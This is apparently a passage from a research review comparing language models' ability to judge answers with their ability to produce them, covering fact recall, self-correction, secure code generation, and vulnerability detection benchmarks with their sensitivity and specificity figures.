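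Instead, models in all the families could distinguish a correct version of a fact from an incorrect one before they could state the fact. With more training, production usually caught up. One plausible reason is that judging requires a choice between two words, whereas stating the fact requires producing an entire unfamiliar name, with a chance of error at each step.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, production scores collapsed quickly, while judgement scores declined more slowly and levelled off higher. At least for isolated facts, later training can therefore damage a model's ability to produce an answer more than its ability to recognise it.

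When a fact changed, the models were worse at judging answers than at producing them. After training on a new answer, they gave it instead of the old one, but as judges they accepted both. The training text had not marked the old answer as wrong. A theorem by Karbasi and colleagues suggests the same difficulty in learning from correct examples alone.

These results count against the idea that training on plain text always favours production. They don't refute it for skills that need several steps of reasoning, because Davidson and colleagues deliberately used only single facts. The models could also answer questions before the experiment began, so it shows how they absorb new facts but not how they first learned to judge.

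The commercial model families GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. When judging scores, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, an average of 84%. The rough correction for guessing lowers that average to 68%, which is still higher than its rate of producing the right score.

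The gap between recalling and recognising a fact depended on how much had been written about it. For well-documented share prices, the models did both well and the gap nearly disappeared. For obscure lottery results from early years, they did both poorly. For facts between these extremes, they could recognise answers they couldn't recall. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

Song and colleagues' near-zero gap on trivia is consistent with this. Davidson and colleagues gave the model a candidate answer, which could be one it would never have thought of. In Song and colleagues' test, the model could only keep answers it had already produced, and it had found even the wrong ones plausible enough to write. If the right answer never came up, filtering could not help, even if the model would have recognised that answer.

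### Errors in a model's own output

A model may correct a mistake in someone else's text but miss the same mistake in its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. A model that corrected the error in the user's message evidently had the knowledge needed to correct it.

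Tsui measures the "blind spot" as a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own answer ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in user messages but only 40% of those in its own answers has a blind spot of 50%, because its correction rate is half as high for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.

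Tsui traces the problem to the example conversations that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In most ordinary collections, the median example contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Further training on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training.

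This supports a narrower version of the training-objective hypothesis. A model trained to predict text can still notice its errors, but it seems less likely to do so if the text contains no self-corrections. A fuller explanation is still missing. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier methods for improving self-correction don't formally explain why producing an error makes a model less likely to detect it.

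Planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the same models as if someone else had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these mistakes. They may be unable to recognise the rest in any setting, though the test can't show whether they lack the knowledge or fail to use it. A model reviewing its own code may likewise gain little from treating the code as someone else's.

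### Conditions that favour each direction

The percentages from Li and colleagues and from West and colleagues are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are poor estimates for current models. Some of the patterns also appear in newer models. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 recognised thinly documented facts better than they recalled them, and smaller Gemma 3 models learned less from their own judgments than from true labels.

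Simple self-contradiction seems to have become less common in some newer models, judging by o3-mini, but models' bias towards their own work is more persistent. This bias was weaker in Claude Sonnet 4 but still present, and *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of it in models that reason about sound.

Language models are better at judging answers than producing them when the candidates they are given include the right answer and the wrong ones clearly differ from it. The advantage is largest for facts that appear in the training data often enough for the model to recognise but too rarely for it to recall. When a model judges its own answers, judging has an advantage only if the answers vary in quality and the model is able to check them. In the case of sudoku, only the largest models could do the checking.

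Language models are better at producing answers than at judging them when many answers are acceptable and the model can write a familiar one, but judging requires it to tell nearly identical candidates apart. GPT-4's trouble with the subtle XSUM summaries fits this description. Models also judge less well when their training text gives new answers without marking the old ones as wrong, and when they review their own mistakes.

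Stronger models check answers better but also make subtler mistakes. Saunders and colleagues found that as models got larger, their ability to criticise summaries improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. The trend was less clear on their artificial tasks, and they saw no strong reason to treat it as a general rule.

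## Experiments on writing secure code and reviewing it

Subtle programming mistakes are often security mistakes, because a program can do everything its user asked and still be vulnerable. Several studies from 2026 claim that models write vulnerabilities they would recognise if asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) presents this as a finding about current AI systems in general. Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, a security start-up, and used its analysis tool, COBALT, in the study.

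### Vulnerabilities with a witness

Blain and Noiseux asked seven models to write 500 programs each. The requests resembled ordinary programming jobs, such as writing a C function that reads n integers and returns them as a list. COBALT found a vulnerability in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o and varied much more by subject, from 25% for cryptography to 87% for integer arithmetic.

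COBALT first searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as a `malloc` whose size comes from an unguarded multiplication. It then translates the pattern into a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. For a list of 4-byte integers, the formula is

(4 × n) mod 2^32 < n

where n can be any 32-bit number. Multiplying a whole number by 4 never makes it smaller, so the inequality can hold only if the product has wrapped round. Z3 doesn't have to try four billion values. It can treat the 32 binary digits of n as unknowns and use logic to rule out whole groups of values at once. One solution is 2^30 + 1, the value from the earlier worked example, and this number is the witness. If no solution exists, Z3 can prove that too.

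The formula misses some overflows. For example, when n is 2^30 + 2^29, the product wraps to 2^31, which is still larger than n. This doesn't matter here, because a single witness is enough.

Blain and Noiseux obtained witnesses for 1,055 programs, a little over half of those that COBALT flagged. The rest only matched a suspicious pattern. Even a witness proves less than the paper's phrase "formally proven exploitable" suggests. It shows that the multiplication can wrap, but the formula allows any value of n, even one that the rest of the program would reject. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, while on most current computers C would do this multiplication in 64 bits, where 2^32 + 4 fits. The researchers ran attacks on seven vulnerabilities and six worked, but the sample is small and they chose it themselves.

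### A review without safe programs

Blain and Noiseux tested whether the models could recognise these flaws by returning 89 programs with witnesses to the models that had written them and asking for a security review. The models identified 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The researchers compared this figure with the 55.8% and concluded that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to apply it when writing code.

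The two percentages come from different experiments. The 89 programs come from the earlier one, which used 50 prompts and five models. One of those five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is not among the seven models behind the 55.8%. The results of the earlier experiment follow.

| Model | Vulnerable programs, ordinary prompt | Vulnerable programs, security prompt | Own proven vulnerabilities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
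| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% | 12 of 18 |
| All five | 64.8% | 60.8% | 70 of 89 |

The contrast would look even stronger with the matching figure of 64.8%. The main problem is that the models reviewed only vulnerable programs, so 78.7% is their sensitivity, and how often they would wrongly flag secure programs is unknown. Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its flawed programs, but a model that called every program vulnerable would get the same result.

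The models' verdicts could be very useful or of little use, depending on their specificity. If the models had reviewed all 250 programs in the earlier set with the same sensitivity, they would have been correct on about 79% of them at a specificity of 80%, but only about 62% at a specificity of 30%, which is worse than calling every program vulnerable.

Low specificity is a realistic worry, because a model asked to look for vulnerabilities may report some even in safe code. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write nine office scripts, then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review each script and list no more than five vulnerabilities. It listed exactly five every time. The 45 findings fell into 17 kinds, ranging from serious flaws to "dead code" (code that never runs). Every script may have had at least five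 vulnerabilities, or Claude Code may have kept listing problems until it reached the limit. Including a few safe scripts would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave the opposite instruction, telling GPT-4o to report only what it detected "with high confidence". GPT-4o judged all the code in their study for six kinds of weakness, including some code it had written itself. The instruction should raise specificity and lower sensitivity. The number of vulnerabilities a model reports therefore depends partly on how the researchers word the request.

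### Choosing between secure and insecure versions

A fairer method, as with patched pairs, is to show a judge secure and insecure programs for the same task and ask it to pick a secure one. *SPLASH* includes such a test, based on 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks. Each task has security tests that run the code, so the labels don't depend on anyone's opinion.

When a group contains both secure and insecure programs, picking at random gives a secure one 54% of the time. In a smaller comparison, a frontier language model acting as judge picked a secure one 68% of the time. This is evidence that the model can tell secure programs from insecure ones, but it is a much less impressive result than 70 out of 89.

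The method that the paper proposes reached 77% in the same comparison without asking for a verdict at all. It gives a model the finished program and measures how readily the model would copy it out, token by token, under two different instructions. One is to review the code for security and the other is to review it for style. The score for each token is

d = log p(token, style review) − log p(token, security review)

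where p is the probability that the model assigns to the token already in the program. A high score means that the model would happily keep this token when tidying the code but would want to change it when securing the code. In one example, a calculator program ran whatever the user typed as program code. At the dangerous spot, the style reviewer gave the existing token a probability of 51% and the security reviewer gave it less than 1%, so d was above 3.9. Adding up the scores over a whole program gives its total, and the method picks the program with the lowest total.

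A model's probabilities can separate secure from insecure code better than another model's stated verdicts do. But the language-model judge was better at naming the faulty line, with 70% against 54% for the probability method.

The reviewing model is not necessarily the one that wrote the code, so these figures describe how well models judge code in general, not how well they review their own. A direct test of self-review would give a model a mix of its own secure and insecure programs and ask it to tell them apart. No published study seems to have done this with the frontier models of 2026. One difficulty is that these models write few insecure programs. At the 6% rate *SPLASH* measured for Claude Opus 5, a set of 80 tasks with one program each would yield only about five.

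### Knowing the rules

In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about secure programming. They wrote 6,382 questions based on 456 rules, covering what a rule says, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. Each of the four models tested averaged at least 86.2% on each of the three rule catalogues.

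The second part of the KAUGE framework tests whether the same models write secure code. It uses CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short programming tasks in five languages. Each task involves a risky operation, but the description doesn't mention security. Each program has to pass functional tests and withstand a test attack.

| Model and method | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
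|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary prompt | 68.9% | 41.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, security prompt | 68.1% | 42.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, self-criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, ordinary prompt | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, security prompt | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, self-criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, as an agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

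Patir and colleagues subtract the share of secure, working programs from the knowledge score and call the difference the knowledge-actuation gap. It averages 47.9 points on CWEval. Much of this gap is unrelated to security. Qwen2.5-14B failed 58.8% of the tasks, but this includes 31.1% where its code didn't work and 27.7% where the code worked but was insecure. Guessing also inflates the knowledge score, since many questions offer only two answers.

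A high score on these questions doesn't mean that a model can spot a vulnerability. Each question states the rule, whereas a reviewer has to notice which rule matters, find where it applies and check whether the code follows it. In one task, a program had to put a user's text into the header of a web response. A model with extra security training followed the rule "validate all input" but still wrote a vulnerable program, because it checked the text's character encoding and not whether the text contained line breaks, which an attacker could use to add headers.

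Patir and colleagues had two small language models judge whether working programs contained the defences that the rules recommend, with a third verdict to settle disagreements, and compared the verdicts with the results of the test attacks. The attack failed in 1,100 cases where the judges didn't find the expected defence, and succeeded in 287 where they did. Checking whether code follows a rule is evidently a poor way to tell whether it is vulnerable.

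Given the results on the questions, simple ignorance of the rules is unlikely to explain most failures. Across ten models, those with higher knowledge scores tended to write more secure, working code on CWEval (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order on both). But a generally more capable model would probably do better on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that knowing the rules makes the code secure.

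### When the prompt asks for security

Blain and Noiseux tested whether models write insecure code because prompts don't ask for secure code. When they told five models to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow, the share of vulnerable programs fell by 4 points, from 64.8% to 60.8%. In the KAUGE study, a security prompt raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's share of secure, working programs by about 12 points.

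These results are more consistent than they seem, because the 4 points are an average over five models and the 12 points are one model's improvement. In both studies, the instruction helped some models and hardly helped others. Mistral Large also improved by 12 points in the first study, and Qwen2.5-14B improved by only 1.7 points in the second.

The gains also depend on the kind of flaw. Blain and Noiseux saw modest gains in password handling and cryptography but almost none in memory allocation, which makes up a fifth of their prompts. CWEval covers 31 kinds of weakness, including many from web programming. For some of these, such as a user's text ending up inside a database command, one familiar technique solves the problem, and a model may need only a reminder to use it. Most of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's gains came from tasks where its code already worked and lacked only the defence. Across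 all tasks, 20 went from failing the security test to passing it, and 6 went from passing to failing.

The scoring also differs, because COBALT checks for a guard in the code while CWEval runs an attack. A model writing for a 64-bit computer might reasonably leave out a guard that COBALT requires.

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked models to write warnings about the vulnerabilities that might arise in a programming task, then use them as a guide when writing the code. Insecure output fell by 1.9% on average and by 12.4% for GPT-4o. The most useful warnings identified the weakness, how it could arise in that task and how to avoid it. Small models often couldn't write such warnings, and some did slightly worse with their own advice.

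So models write insecure code partly because the prompt doesn't ask for security, though this applies mainly to models that can write secure code when asked. When the prompt did ask for security, about 12% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs still failed the attack test.

### Insecure patterns in the training data

Blain and Noiseux suspect that models omit the guard before `malloc` because most C code on the internet omits it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues more broadly that models trained on public code reproduce its security flaws, and that different models make the same errors because they train on similar data.

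*SPLASH* gives some support to the idea that models pick up insecure coding habits from shared training data. The choice of task accounts for 57% of the variation in whether a working program is insecure, and the choice of model for only 6%. For 86% of the insecure working programs, the model's other working attempts at the same task were all insecure too.

Every model is also likely to fail every time if the security tests check for something the prompt doesn't mention. None of these studies counted how often the insecure patterns occur in the training data, so their results can't distinguish failures caused by the training data from failures caused by unstated requirements.

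Any habits that models learn from training data can change. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, collected 380,800 programs from 32 models in seven families, again using CWEval. In every family, the newest models wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest ones did. However, every family still produced some programs that worked but were insecure, and the newest OpenAI and Google models got worse at some memory and integer weaknesses that their predecessors had handled. An average improvement in security can therefore hide a decline on one kind of flaw.

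### Knowledge that doesn't reach the code

The third explanation is that a model has the relevant knowledge while it is writing code but doesn't apply it. This is easier to observe in models that reason in writing before they answer. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six such models from 2026 whose developers let users read the full reasoning. Between 13.2% and 35.6% of the models' working programs were insecure on CWEval, and between 42.6% and 61.3% were insecure on a second benchmark.

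In one case, Qwen3.6 had to write a program that builds a web address from a trusted domain and some text from the user. Its reasoning identified two punctuation marks that would make the user's text invalid, but the check it then drafted covered neither. It reread the draft, judged the check sufficient and delivered a program that could send requests to an attacker's server.

This resembles the blind spot Tsui found for errors in a model's own unfinished answer. It may also help explain why Blain and Noiseux got better results from review, since they gave the code back as new material. However, neither study compared the two settings on the same programs.

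Mentioning security in the reasoning did not guarantee secure code either. Han and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for words such as "secure" and "vulnerability". Of the runs that contained them, between 5.4% and 61.1% ended in insecure code, depending on the model and the benchmark. A word search is a crude measure, because a model can mention security without examining anything.

A specific warning helped much more. Han and colleagues built a scanner that checks the draft as the model writes it. When a statement matches one of its rules, the scanner interrupts with a description of the flaw and a suggested fix, then lets the model continue reasoning. They tested it with two models on tasks where those models had produced vulnerabilities without it. The share of runs that ended in secure, working code rose from under 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%.

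That estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers had calibrated the scanner's rules to the code in the study. It still suggests that these two models could usually write the secure version once alerted to the problem, which they could not reliably notice on their own.

### An internal direction for code security

Some researchers look for the missing knowledge inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the current token as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, showed six models pairs of programs that differed in whether they were secure. They recorded these numbers when the answer marked the secure program and when it marked the insecure one, and subtracted the averages:

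v = average(secure answer) − average(insecure answer)

If each list had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then v would be (2, 0), so the averages for secure and insecure code differ only in the first number. v is called a direction, and researchers can measure how closely the model's state at any moment points along it.

In one example, the state pointed along v for a function that stored passwords with a sound method and against v for one that used an outdated method. Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are "often aware" of flaws as they write them.

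"Aware" is a strong word for this, since the measurement shows only that a model's internal state differs between secure and insecure code. That difference could partly reflect familiar names, such as the name of a notoriously weak method. The direction that separates secure from insecure code was similar for Python, C++ and Java. It had little in common with the direction that separates correct programs from buggy ones, especially in the general-purpose models, so it doesn't just reflect general code quality.

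A stronger test is to change the state and see whether the code changes. Wendlinger and colleagues added v to the numbers in one layer while the model was writing, a technique called steering. On a benchmark of 91 prompts, this raised the share of secure, working programs by 0.9 to 7.5 points for all six models. On CWEval, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13.6% to 16.8% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite from 16.8% to 20.1%.

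The direction therefore influences what the models write, at least a little. After steering, however, these two models still failed to produce a secure, working program in about four out of five attempts. The gains should have been far larger if the models already had all the knowledge they needed and steering only had to activate it. The direction may capture only a small part of what they know, or models of this size, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, may not know enough. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it provides little evidence about frontier models.

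### Repairing code after review

If models recognise more flaws than they avoid, letting them review and revise their own code should help. In the KAUGE study, self-criticism raised the share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's working programs that were secure from 71.3% to 95.8%, but the number of programs that were both working and secure fell slightly.

| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on 119 tasks | Before self-criticism | After self-criticism |
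|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 72 | 68 |
| Works but is insecure | 29 | 3 |
| Doesn't work | 18 | 48 |

Almost all the insecure working programs disappeared after the review, but the main change in the totals was 30 more broken programs. In one of them, the model had replaced an encryption method with a more modern one. This was sensible for security, but the program no longer did what the task asked because the other half of the system could not decrypt the result. The review would have looked successful if the study had counted only vulnerabilities.

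The same model did far better when run as an agent, producing secure, working code in 91.6% of the tasks. Patir and colleagues attribute the gain to better software construction, because the agent received no reports from the attack tests and the underlying model was the same. Better construction can't fully explain the gain, since the share of working programs that were secure also rose, from 71.3% to 94.8%. The agent's tools, extra steps and built-in instructions could each have contributed, but the study didn't test them separately.

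The benefit also depends on the task. For complete web applications, the agent raised the share of secure, working results only from 34.2% to 41.8%. In *SPLASH*, about a third of the working programs written by coding agents were insecure, which also suggests that tools alone don't make code secure.

Outside feedback gives a model more reliable information than its own opinion does. Yan and colleagues ran the code scanner CodeQL on each program and passed its findings back to the model. The rate of targeted vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code fell by 7.3% to 15.7%, depending on the benchmark. The strongest models did about as well when they explained the findings themselves as when GPT-4o explained them.

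However, CodeQL also did the scoring, and it misses many weaknesses, so a program that passes may still be vulnerable. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples and people found it in 74%.

The method in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) finalizes a set of functional and security tests before programming starts. It accepts a repair only if at least one of the two test scores rises and neither falls, so a model can't improve security by breaking a function that the tests cover.

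## Experiments on telling vulnerable code from safe code

The self-review rates in the previous section measured only sensitivity, but a patched-pair test also measures specificity. The judge is given both versions of a function, usually in separate queries, and gets credit only for flagging the vulnerable one and clearing the repaired one.

Finding a known vulnerability is much easier for a model than telling vulnerable code from safe code. The request suggests that the code has a vulnerability, and a model that reports an overflow near every memory copy will be right whenever the examiner has picked code with that bug.

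### PrimeVul and its successors

Ding, Fu and colleagues (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024) made patched pairs a standard test with PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ functions from real projects. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. The researchers checked 50 functions labelled vulnerable in a popular older collection and found only 24% of the labels correct, compared with 86% to 92% for PrimeVul's two labelling methods.

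A pair of verdicts has four possible outcomes. The table gives GPT-4's results when it reasoned in writing first.

| Outcome | GPT-4 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both versions flagged | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both versions cleared | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Both verdicts wrong (reversed) | 8.3% | 24.7% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not beat random guessing. That is true of the first row, but guessing gets both versions of a pair wrong about as often as it gets both right, while GPT-4 got both right somewhat more often than it got both wrong. It could therefore tell the versions apart a little, but it often gave both the same verdict, which hid most of this ability.

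Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) express this as a formula in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Suppose a judge flags every function with the same probability p.

- both flagged = p²
- both cleared = (1 − p)²
- both right = reversed = p(1 − p)

For such a judge, the share of right pairs minus the share of reversed pairs is zero for any p. Cichoń and Dmitruk call this difference the net score.

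Sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% plus the net score. Sensitivity is the share of pairs judged correctly plus the share with both versions flagged, and specificity is the share judged correctly plus the share with both versions cleared. The relationship holds because the four outcomes total 100%.

They tested seven models, through interfaces run by the models' developers or hosts, on five published sets of pairs and one of their own. The results below are for 1,000 pairs from their own set. Sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the four outcomes.

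| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 78.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 65.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 71.0% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 93.0% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 75.6% | 27.0% |

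GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 84% of the repaired ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, labelled more pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions correctly than Claude Opus 4.8 did. It also reversed far more pairs, calling the vulnerable function safe and the repaired one vulnerable, so its net score was lower, at 9.5 points against 15.8.

On PrimeVul's own pairs, Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. GPT-4 got 13% in 2024, in the middle of that range. The prompts and samples differed, but these scores show no sign of the rapid progress models have made at writing code. Across all six sets, the seven models' scores ranged from 6% to 25%. The study didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

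A model can score well on F1, the more common measure, without reliably telling vulnerable code from safe code. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, so a judge that flags everything in a balanced set gets 0.67. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets, but got only 8% to 12% of the pairs in those sets right.

### Why the scores are so low

Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models, for a total of 68. Of these, 64 gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than would be expected if the two verdicts were independent. The verdict seems to depend mainly on the text the two versions share, and the patch often doesn't change it.

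Some of the poor results are due to the test itself. Ding and colleagues admit that judging a single function "may be asking an impossible question", because its safety can depend on checks elsewhere in the program. Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do on the same pairs, so nobody knows what a good score would be. But missing context doesn't explain why a model would still flag a function after a repair has added the missing check inside it.

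Some evidence suggests that the models contain more information about whether code is vulnerable than their verdicts show. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to rank the vulnerable version of each pair above the repaired one. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probe typically ranked them correctly 78% of the time. The verdicts of six smaller models, scored the same way on the full set of pairs, were correct 50% to 57% of the time.

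Most patches add code, though, so this probe may have learned to pick the version with more code rather than the safer one. On the 125 pairs where the patch removed code, its typical success rate fell to 55%, close to chance. Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one on its own. *Reva* (2026) describes a detector that probes a model's internal state and judges each function separately. Using GLM-5.3-Flash, it was right about 66% of the time in cross-validation on PrimeVul.

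### Side-by-side comparison, notes and extra steps

Showing a model both versions at once changes the task. *TREAT* (2025) does this with PrimeVul pairs, and the model labels each version. A good score on such a test could be misleading, because the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. A model might get most of those pairs right by assuming the longer version is the repaired one, without judging security. The test also differs from reviewing unfamiliar code, where the reviewer has no second version for comparison.

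Conventional analysis tools help models less than one might expect. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models notes from a program that works out which checks protect each risky operation. In a pilot with 30 PrimeVul pairs, deepseek-chat judged 10 pairs correctly without the notes and 11 with them. With the same facts presented as a checklist, it judged five or six correctly, because it called more functions safe after working through the list.

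The main study used 916 pairs and eleven model configurations. True notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. When a note falsely claimed that a missing check existed, the share of real vulnerabilities that models caught fell by up to 19 points. Accuracy never fell significantly when a note falsely claimed that a repaired function lacked its check, and it often rose because the model looked for the check and found it.

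So models can often check a specific claim that they would not have raised or dismissed unprompted. As a fix based on this, Liu and Gao had the model check each note in a separate query and then showed it which notes had failed. When the notes gave false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 points for one model on 300 new pairs. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

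More elaborate systems have scored higher. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that first describes how the code should behave and then judges the function against that description. It got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right, while the best result they found for an untuned model on any published set was about 22%. Adding agents is not enough by itself, since a system in which four copies of GPT-4o discussed the code got only 18.6% of the same pairs right.

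### The AISLE tests

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that had found and exploited old vulnerabilities in widely used software. Fort then reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how much of that analysis cheaper models could reproduce. Fort founded AISLE, which sells vulnerability discovery and benefits if customers accept his argument that the system around a model matters more than the model.

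The first test used a 17-year-old vulnerability in the operating system FreeBSD. The vulnerable function copies part of a network message into a 128-byte buffer without checking that it fits, a flaw closely similar to the one in the 24-byte example. Fort isolated the function, explained that the length came from the network, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it in a single query without tools. All eight found the overflow, including the smallest, which uses 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

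After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of these models the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions of the function through the models, three times each. The table lists the six models with complete results.

| Model | Vulnerable version flagged | Repaired version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
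| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Together the models had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of one third. In many of the false alarms, the models claimed that an attacker could get past the new check by supplying a negative length, but in FreeBSD that length is unsigned, so it can't be negative. Asking each model several times and taking the majority verdict would not have raised the specificity, because it leaves only two of the six models right.

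Fort accepted the criticism and published the results as an update. He also suspects that his prompt pushed the models towards reporting something.

The second test used a subtler, 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, a related operating system. To spot it, a model has to work out what happens when counters wrap around, much like the multiplication in the section on theory. GPT-OSS-120B recovered the whole chain of reasoning and suggested essentially the right fix. Kimi K2 recovered part of it, and the other six models did worse. Qwen3 32B called this code "robust", although it had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity perfectly.

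The third test used safe code that looked vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's text becomes part of a database command. The program makes a list of three items with the user's text in the middle, deletes the first item, and takes the second of the remaining two. That item is a fixed word, so the user's text never reaches the database.

Fort gave this snippet to more than 25 models. GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro traced the list correctly, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B and many expensive models wrongly reported an injection. GPT-OSS-120B had been the only model to make no errors on the FreeBSD pair, so its success on one safe function didn't carry over to another.

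Fort sees this as nearly the reverse of the usual advantage of large models. One snippet is weak evidence for that, especially as the grading was inconsistent. Fort counts Claude Opus 4.5 among the failures in his text but marks it as borderline correct in his table. The test also measures only specificity, so a model that called all code safe would have passed.

Fort also asked seven models whether an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD overflow. All of them outlined an approach, and he graded their answers from B to A. But he had told them in the question which of the system's protections did not apply, so they were partly repeating the prompt. When he described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome, none found the same solution, though several suggested others. He didn't test any of these ideas. The answers show that cheap models can discuss exploitation plausibly, but this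 is much weaker evidence that they can exploit a flaw than a working exploit would be.

### How many alarms would be real

Because vulnerable functions are rare, a judge with a specificity of one third raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and the judge matches the combined results of the six models. It flags all 10 vulnerable functions, but also two thirds of the 990 safe ones, which makes 660 false alarms. Only 10 of the 670 alarms, or about 1.5%, are real, so a developer would have to read 67 reports on average to find one vulnerability.

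| Specificity | False alarms among 990 safe functions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 660 | 1.5% |
| 90% | 99 | 9% |
| 99% | About 10 | 50% |
| 99.5% | About 5 | 67% |

All four rows assume that the judge misses no vulnerabilities, but in practice a stricter judge misses more. In 2024, Ding and colleagues measured how many vulnerabilities a judge misses when it is strict enough to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. Five small models they had trained for the task missed 89% to 92%. In the example, such a model would find about one of the 10 vulnerabilities and raise about five false alarms.

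The figure of 660 is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code, because a newly repaired function still contains the risky operation that made it vulnerable, while many safe functions contain nothing suspicious. Fort's one third comes from a single repaired function, so it is not a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate for a whole program. But even a judge that correctly identified 90% of safe functions would raise about ten false alarms for every real one.

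### Whole files and whole subsystems

Critics objected that Fort had isolated the vulnerable function, that his prompts gave hints, and that he had run too few trials. He concedes that isolating the code makes his results an upper bound on what a model would achieve when searching alone, but replies that a well-designed system narrows the search before asking the model to judge the code.

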